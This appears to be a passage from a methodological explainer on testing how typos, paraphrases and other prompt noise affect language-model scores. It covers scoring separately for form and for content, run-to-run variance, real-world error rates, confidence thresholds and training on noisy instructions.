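An answer in the wrong form is a real failure if software has to read it, as with JSON, or if the prompt asks for that form, as with IFEval's constraints.

In other tests, strict scoring can be misleading. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues treat following a format as an important ability, but argue that it should not affect how other abilities are measured.

A tester can score each saved response both strictly and for content alone without running the model again. If a perturbation lowers the strict score by ten points and the content score by one, it mainly harms the form of the answers.

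### Three sources of chance

Even a perfect scorer leaves variation between runs, between random edits and between samples of questions. Each needs a different kind of repetition.

#### Repeated runs

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that responses to identical requests can vary even on hosted services that should give the same output every time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites a study in which differences in the computing set-up caused accuracy at temperature zero to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

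Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that Brittlebench's single runs cannot separate this variation from the effect of a perturbation. Their two-part formula assumes that the variation is negligible. This assumption is more plausible for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero, than for GPT-5, which they ran with some reasoning. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about single-run tests in general and uses three runs instead.

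Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran enough repeats to measure both kinds of variability. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 responses per prompt from each model. The table shows where the variance came from.

| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
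|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Only four of the prompts were minor variations on the basic one, such as a rewording or a version with typos. Others changed what the model was asked to do, for instance with an instruction to avoid generic ideas, so the 36.4% does not measure sensitivity to harmless changes.

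The second column shows that a single run can mislead. If a tester compared how many ideas one model produced for two prompts, using one response per prompt, chance would account for about 69% of the variance in the difference. With ten responses per prompt, it would account for about 18%.

#### Repeated edits

A test whose typos all come from a single random seed measures the effect of only one set of typos, and rerunning the same damaged prompts would not show the effect of a different set. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains more generally that agreement between runs of one prompt is evidence only about that prompt and that model. To draw conclusions about typos in general, the tester needs several versions of each item, each made with a different seed.

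#### Different questions

The word "seed" can also refer to the choice of questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (June 2026) ranked 20 prompts with five seeds, using greedy decoding and a new sample of questions for each seed. It therefore measures how much a ranking depends on the sample, not how much it varies between runs on the same questions.

Prompt rankings based on 50 GSM8K questions agreed only weakly with each other, but agreement improved with larger samples. With 200 questions, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 for Mistral-7B, 0.91 for Phi-3-mini and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B. The best prompt was still uncertain. If several prompts are almost equally good, chance largely determines which one ranks first. With 200 questions from MMLU, a different prompt ranked first for Mistral-7B in each of the five samples.

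The paper suggests choosing a prompt by its average score minus a penalty for inconsistency. The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. In tests on held-out samples, this method did better than choosing by average score alone in six of 18 cases, worse in four and the same in eight.

Scoring errors may have affected this study too. Qwen2.5-7B's chosen prompts scored only 23% to 35% on GSM8K, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, scored 70% to 84% in tests by other researchers. The prompts set different rules for the output, so the rankings may partly reflect which prompts produced answers that the scoring program could read.

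### A test that separates the causes

The following design measures the effect of typos on one model while estimating the effects of scoring and chance.

1. Choose 200 items and save them.
2. Make three typo versions of each item with different seeds, and reject any version that changes the correct answer.
3. Run each typo version three times and the clean prompt nine times, with the same settings. Mix the order of the requests, so that a change on the provider's servers cannot affect only one kind of prompt.
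4. Score every response twice, once strictly and once for content. If an LLM judge does the second, show it the clean question and don't reveal which version produced the response. Have a person check a sample of the flips.
5. For each item, subtract the average result with typos from the average clean result. The mean of these differences is the drop, and their standard deviation divided by the square root of 200 is its standard error.

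This takes 3,600 responses. To find out how much the particular typos matter, the tester can compare the three typo versions of each item:

V_version = B − V_run ÷ R

R is the number of runs per version, here three. V_run is the average variance between runs of the same version. B is the average variance between the versions' pass rates within an item. The subtraction removes the part of B that chance would produce. Both variances should be calculated by dividing by one less than the number of results, the usual correction for small samples.

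This works even for the model that answers true/false questions by tossing a coin, which gets a high brittleness score when each version is run only once. Its V_run is 0.25 and, with three runs per version, its B is about 0.083, so the estimate of V_version is about zero, which is correct.

As a further check, the tester can divide the nine clean runs into three groups of three and analyse the groups as if they were three different versions. Since the prompts are identical, any differences between the groups must come from chance. The next table shows how to interpret the main patterns.

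| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The strict score falls but the content score does not | Typos changed the form of the answers |
| Typo versions differ no more than the clean groups do | Chance explains the differences between versions |
| Typo versions differ more than the clean groups do | Some typos do more harm than others |
| The content score falls by a similar amount in all three versions | Typos in general do harm |

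Wang warns that estimating the variation between runs from their overall scores is very imprecise when there are only a handful of runs. It is better to measure the variance between runs on each question, average it over the questions and divide by the number of questions. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

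#### More items or more runs

A tester who only wants to know the size of the drop should usually use the available responses to test new items. Suppose a model passes about 80% of items, half of the variance in its results comes from chance differences between runs, and the true effect of typos varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. The design above could detect a drop of about 3.3 points at the 5% level. Running 1,800 items once clean and once with typos would take the same 3,600 responses and could detect a drop of 2.1 points, but it would not show how much of the flipping was due to chance.

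*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found the same advantage when estimating a model's overall score on MMLU. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget mainly for new questions and then for new wordings. Scores ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, so wording mattered little compared with the choice of questions.

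Many benchmarks are so small that evaluators run out of new items, which makes repeated runs more valuable. Repeated runs help most in paired comparisons, because differences in question difficulty largely cancel out. When Wang compared pairs of models on 500 MATH problems, the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much standard error as chance variation between runs.

How much each source of error matters also depends on the scorer, so a small pilot test is worthwhile. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed a safety benchmark in which differences involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated score, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding judges would have improved that test far more than adding wordings or repeating the same calls.

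## What test scores say about real use

Even a test with reliable scoring and many repeated runs can be a poor guide to how a model behaves with real users. People misspell perhaps 1% to 3% of the words they type, while typo tests usually misspell 5% to 30%. A drop in test scores predicts failures in real use only if the test's typos resemble the ones users make, occur about as often, and fall on parts of the prompt that the task depends on.

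### Errors in real prompts

The 1% to 3% estimate comes from *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) and applies to typed text in general. About 80% of the misspellings involve a single wrong, missing, extra or swapped letter. Two newer studies counted errors in prompts. In *WaLLM* (2025), Eltigani, Faisal and colleagues ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and found spelling errors in 9% of the queries people typed. *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers wrote for their software, has a typo in roughly one prompt in eight.

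Neither count is precise. Eight of the 96 WhatsApp users sent 83% of the typed queries. The figure for programmers relies on a spell-checker, and only 33% to 40% of its flags were correct in a hand-checked sample of 200.

Still, both figures are consistent with a low error rate per word. Real search users write an average of 12.8 words per message, according to *AutoSim* (2026). If each word independently had a 1% chance of being misspelled, 12% of messages of that length would contain at least one misspelling. With a 3% chance, 32% would. The lightest setting in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* alters 5% of words, a rate that would put at least one typo in 48% of such messages. The heaviest setting alters 30% of words, which would raise that share to 99%.

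Some people make many more errors than average. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) cites evidence that people writing in a second language misspell more words than native speakers, although the kinds of error are similar. Results from a test with many typos may reflect these users' experience better than the average user's.

A model can pass every typo test and still respond badly to prompts that leave out requirements. Misspelling was not the most common problem in the WhatsApp queries. Keyword lists made up 11% of them, and 22% lacked necessary context, such as "what would be a good multivitamin in my case?" In about a third of those cases, the earlier conversation didn't supply the context either. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) reports that when students programmed by writing prompts, their failed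 prompts often omitted the names of a function's inputs or the type of result it should return.

Many of the programmers' prompts in *PromptSet* end with stray spaces or line breaks, so tests that add such padding are probably more realistic for software than for people typing into a chat window.

People also write differently to chatbots than to human staff. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had a language model rate customers' messages. Those written to a person scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness, but had about the same amount of useful detail.

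### Weighting changes by how common they are

Averaging the drops from all perturbations treats rare and common errors alike. To estimate the loss in real use, a tester can multiply each drop by the share of real prompts that contain the change, then add up the results:

expected drop = f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + ...

Here f is the share of prompts with a given change and d is the drop it causes. The table applies this to invented shares for two apps and the average GSM8K drops that Hu and colleagues measured on five models. People type into the first app and dictate to the second, sometimes through software that condenses what they said.

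| Change | Drop, in points | Share in typing app | Share in dictation app |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 20% |
| Neighbouring key | 4.2 | 5% | 0% |
| Swapped letters | 1.9 | 3% | 0% |
| Missed space | 1.0 | 2% | 0% |
| Conversational speech | 5.7 | 0% | 60% |
| Condensed speech | 26.3 | 0% | 20% |

The plain average of the five drops is 7.8 points. The expected drop is 0.3 points for the typing app and 8.7 for the dictation app, so the same test results suggest a negligible problem in one and a serious problem in the other. These estimates assume that each prompt has only one kind of change and that errors are as frequent in real prompts as in the test.

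The large drop for condensed speech calls for some caution because condensing sometimes changed the question. When Hu and colleagues kept only the items that an LLM judge considered unchanged, the average relative loss over six benchmarks fell from 24.1% to 14.9%. A language model also wrote the "spoken" versions, so they don't contain the mistakes of real speech recognition. Reasoning had removed most of the harm from typos, but it did not solve the problem with condensed speech. Qwen3-8B lost 27.0 points on condensed speech without reasoning and 33.5 with it.

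A tester can also weight errors by the harm they cause. Misspelled drug names may be rare, but misreading one could do far more harm than misreading a film title.

### Healthcare and legal prompts

Two studies from June 2026 tested prompts in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on multiple-choice questions from the MedMCQA benchmark. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another restructured sentences or used related phrases. Each condition had 100 questions.

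Using synonyms lowered GPT-3.5's share of valid responses from 99.2% to 96.1%, and restructuring sentences lowered it to 94.2%. Across the five models, restructuring lowered this share by 4.6 to 5.8 points. Among valid responses, the share that followed the instructions also fell, by 4.0 to 7.4 points.

Alkaeed warns that minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice, but these figures don't show how often a diagnosis became wrong, because the formula for valid responses doesn't require a correct answer. The paper's conclusion still seems to describe the same figures as accuracy. It is also puzzling that two of the medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, supposedly followed instructions more than 97% of the time on the original prompts, since models of this type analyse text and don't normally write answers.

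The synonyms are not very realistic. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" makes a question less like one a patient would write. Replacing "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope" changes the meaning. Faulty substitutions like this one could account for part of a loss of about five responses in 100.

Legal benchmarks also use expert wording. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) point out that the questions present the facts in order and without irrelevant details, work that a lawyer would normally do. In US state courts, about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year involve someone without a lawyer.

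Lou and Shin gave 100 English multiple-choice questions from the legal benchmark LEXam to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They made three kinds of change:

- **Typos:** one in every second, third or fourth word.
- **Surrounding text:** 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery both before and after the question.
- **Interleaved text:** two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

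Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed in all three tests. The paper shows the sizes of the drops only in charts. With only 100 questions, chance may explain some of the changes in rank. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it.

The typos affect 25% to 50% of the words, far more than in ordinary writing. One altered question begins "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements taht do nt apply". The added scenery isn't very realistic either, because nobody would mistake it for evidence. In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, judges and court clerks described different problems in documents from people without lawyers, such as missing facts and important facts buried in a long story.

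Real writing by lay people would make a better test. Lou and Shin also describe an experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Giving a model both sets of claims would show how much the lay wording lowers its accuracy.

### Confidence thresholds

Some software acts on a model's decision only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and sends other decisions to a person. The developer usually sets the threshold on clean text. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested whether such thresholds still work on noisy text.

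The researchers used two models, Jev and Laya, to identify what a user wanted from a voice assistant. Both models give a probability for each option on a list, and Laya had extra training on clean requests for this task. The researchers set thresholds on 1,000 random samples of clean requests, aiming for at least 95% of accepted decisions to be correct. They then applied the thresholds to new clean and noisy requests. The noisy requests had typos in 10% of the words, some neighbouring words swapped, and no capitals, punctuation or accents.

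| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that missed the target, clean | Thresholds that missed the target, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

A 1.3-point drop in Jev's English accuracy made three-quarters of the thresholds miss the 95% target. A threshold misses the target even if 94.9% of the accepted decisions are correct. At least 93.9% of all decisions on noisy text were correct, and the models were usually more confident when they were right, so the accepted decisions were probably at most about a point below the target. A developer who needs a firm 95% should set the threshold using text with realistic errors.

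High confidence also gave little protection against typos chosen to change the model's decision. Brom and Weigang searched for typos that would do this to Laya on 200 Portuguese requests, and one typo was enough on 27.5% of them. Laya's median confidence in the decisions that changed was 99.99% before the typos were added. In English, "open temprature" led Laya to choose playing music instead of checking the weather. Brom and Weigang did not run this search on Jev.

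### Other languages and agents

Thresholds set on English text often failed in other languages, even without typos. Brom and Weigang tested Jev on the same requests in 51 other regional languages and language varieties, and the English thresholds reliably met the 95% target in only eight. Jev's accuracy was between 0.3 and 9.4 points lower than in English, and some of the largest losses were in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh.

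People also make different errors in different languages. Portuguese speakers often leave out accents, for example, but removing them had no measurable effect on Jev. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected real misspellings from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. It found about 9,400 in English, 15,000 in German, 8,200 in Spanish and 14,900 in French. Wikipedia editors may make different mistakes from people typing a quick message.

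There is less evidence on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Hu and colleagues mention agents in their title but tested only single questions. A misread file name could spoil every later step, but an agent that can list the files might notice the mistake. No one has reliably measured either effect yet.

Many tests of agents and chatbots use a language model to play the user, and these simulated users are often too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29.0% of real customers' messages were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% for GPT-4o playing the customer. Simulated customers often gave their full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a real one might just ask for help with "a return under Sarah", leaving the agent to find out the rest.

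*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulated users with the people in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. A grammar checker found an error rate of 9.17 in the real messages, compared with about 2 to 3 for GPT-4o-mini and 2 for Gemma 3. One version of GPT-5.2 reached 9.91 but wrote 659 words per conversation, while real users wrote 150. Adding typos to a simulated user's messages is therefore not enough to make them realistic. EvolIF also uses simulated users, so these differences limit what it can show about real conversations.

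### Training on the changes used in the test

A model trained on the same kinds of changes that a test uses may score higher without handling other errors any better. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 instructions and responses. They damaged some or all of the instructions by deleting common words, deleting random words, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words or adding typos. Most of these changes affected 25% of the words. They then made the same six kinds of changes to the instructions in several benchmarks.

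Training on damaged instructions mostly produced small gains on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When all the test instructions were damaged, models trained only on damaged instructions scored 0 to 1.4 points higher than those trained on clean ones in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 53.8% on BBH after training on damaged instructions and 50.6% after training on clean ones. It had scored 54.9% before any of this training, so damaging the instructions mainly limited the harm that the training did.

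The results on GSM8K look faulty. After training on clean instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 80.6% on clean prompts, 12.6% when a quarter of the prompts were damaged, and 44.6% when all were. This pattern would make sense if the scoring program counted every undamaged prompt in the mixed set as a failure.

Alajrami and colleagues used the same six changes for training and testing, so their results don't show whether the gains carry over to other changes. In another of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B did about as well after training on instructions with all the words shuffled as after training on the originals, perhaps because it could work out each task from the rest of the text. A model that learns to rely less on instructions might miss an important detail in them.

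Training on altered text brought slight gains in two smaller experiments. When Brom and Weigang added noise to half of Laya's training examples, its accuracy on noisy text rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, with no loss on clean text. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that imitated speech. Its accuracy on new conversational prompts rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on clean prompts fell from 60.9% to 58.0%. Lighter training avoided most of this loss but did not improve accuracy on conversational prompts.

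Zhang and Yu came closer to testing whether gains carry over to real use. They trained Mistral-7B to recognize what customers wanted, using messages written to human staff and artificial rewrites of those messages. They then tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. Adding both terse and formal rewrites to the originals raised accuracy by a relative 2.9%. Training on only terse rewrites lowered it by 2.6%, and training on only formal ones lowered it by 1.8%. The combined training set was also about three times as large, so the gain may not come entirely from its variety.

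#### Self-denoising

Another option is to repair a damaged instruction before using it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) call this self-denoising in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. The model receives a few examples and rewrites the instruction until the text stops changing, up to five times. The researchers also trained a version on 2,900 pairs of damaged and original texts.

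Two programs, one that edits letters and one that swaps words, searched for the changes that most reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. The table shows what share of their accuracy on unaltered text the models lost.

| Method | Letter changes | Word changes |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Repeated self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repeated self-denoising, with training | 3.0% | 7.2% |

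On average, self-denoising reduced the performance loss by 44% without training and 59% with training. This is much better than the self-repair of whole prompts in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, probably because Agrawal and colleagues had the model repair only a short, general instruction, so it had less to get wrong.

The untrained version seems more likely than the trained one to work on unfamiliar changes, because Agrawal and colleagues did not adjust the model to particular changes. The trained version learned partly from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions, and it did worse than the untrained version on letter changes. The researchers did not test paraphrases, so we don't know whether either version helps with them.

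### Keeping some kinds of change secret

To find out whether a gain from training extends to other kinds of prompt change, a tester has to keep some kinds out of the training data. A new random seed or fresh questions are not enough, because a model trained on swapped letters would still be tested on swapped letters. The gain from fine-tuning on cousin prompts, for instance, was measured on the same kinds of variant as the training data.

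A tester could publish the typo and padding tests but keep the dictated-text and missing-accent tests secret. If training raises a model's score by eight points on the published tests and one point on the secret ones, most of the gain is specific to the published changes. Developers should not get repeated scores on the secret tests, because they could use those scores to choose between versions of a model and gradually fit it to the tests. The tester also needs to replace the secret changes from time to time. Real users' messages are especially useful for this because they contain errors the tester may not have thought of.

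### When the response should change

Unusual wording can carry information, so a model should not always respond to it as it would to standard wording. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, point out that people sometimes misspell words on purpose, such as by stretching "wow" to show surprise or using a spelling that reflects their dialect or the group they belong to. If a character in a novel speaks in dialect, a translator may need to find an equivalent, and correcting the spelling first would remove the evidence of the dialect.

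Wording can also suggest what kind of response would help. Someone who asks about a medicine in hesitant English may prefer short sentences and common words. The medical advice should be as accurate and complete as it would be for a fluent writer, so a tester should score content and style separately.

Sometimes the model should ask a question instead of answering. Suppose a user writes that a doctor prescribed "5o mg" of a drug, with the letter O in place of the zero. A model that assumes 50 mg passes the test because it gives the same answer as it would to the clean prompt. Asking the user to check the label would be safer, but that response would fail a test that requires the same answer. For a prompt like this, the tester could accept a request for clarification but still require the same dose in every version where the number is clear.
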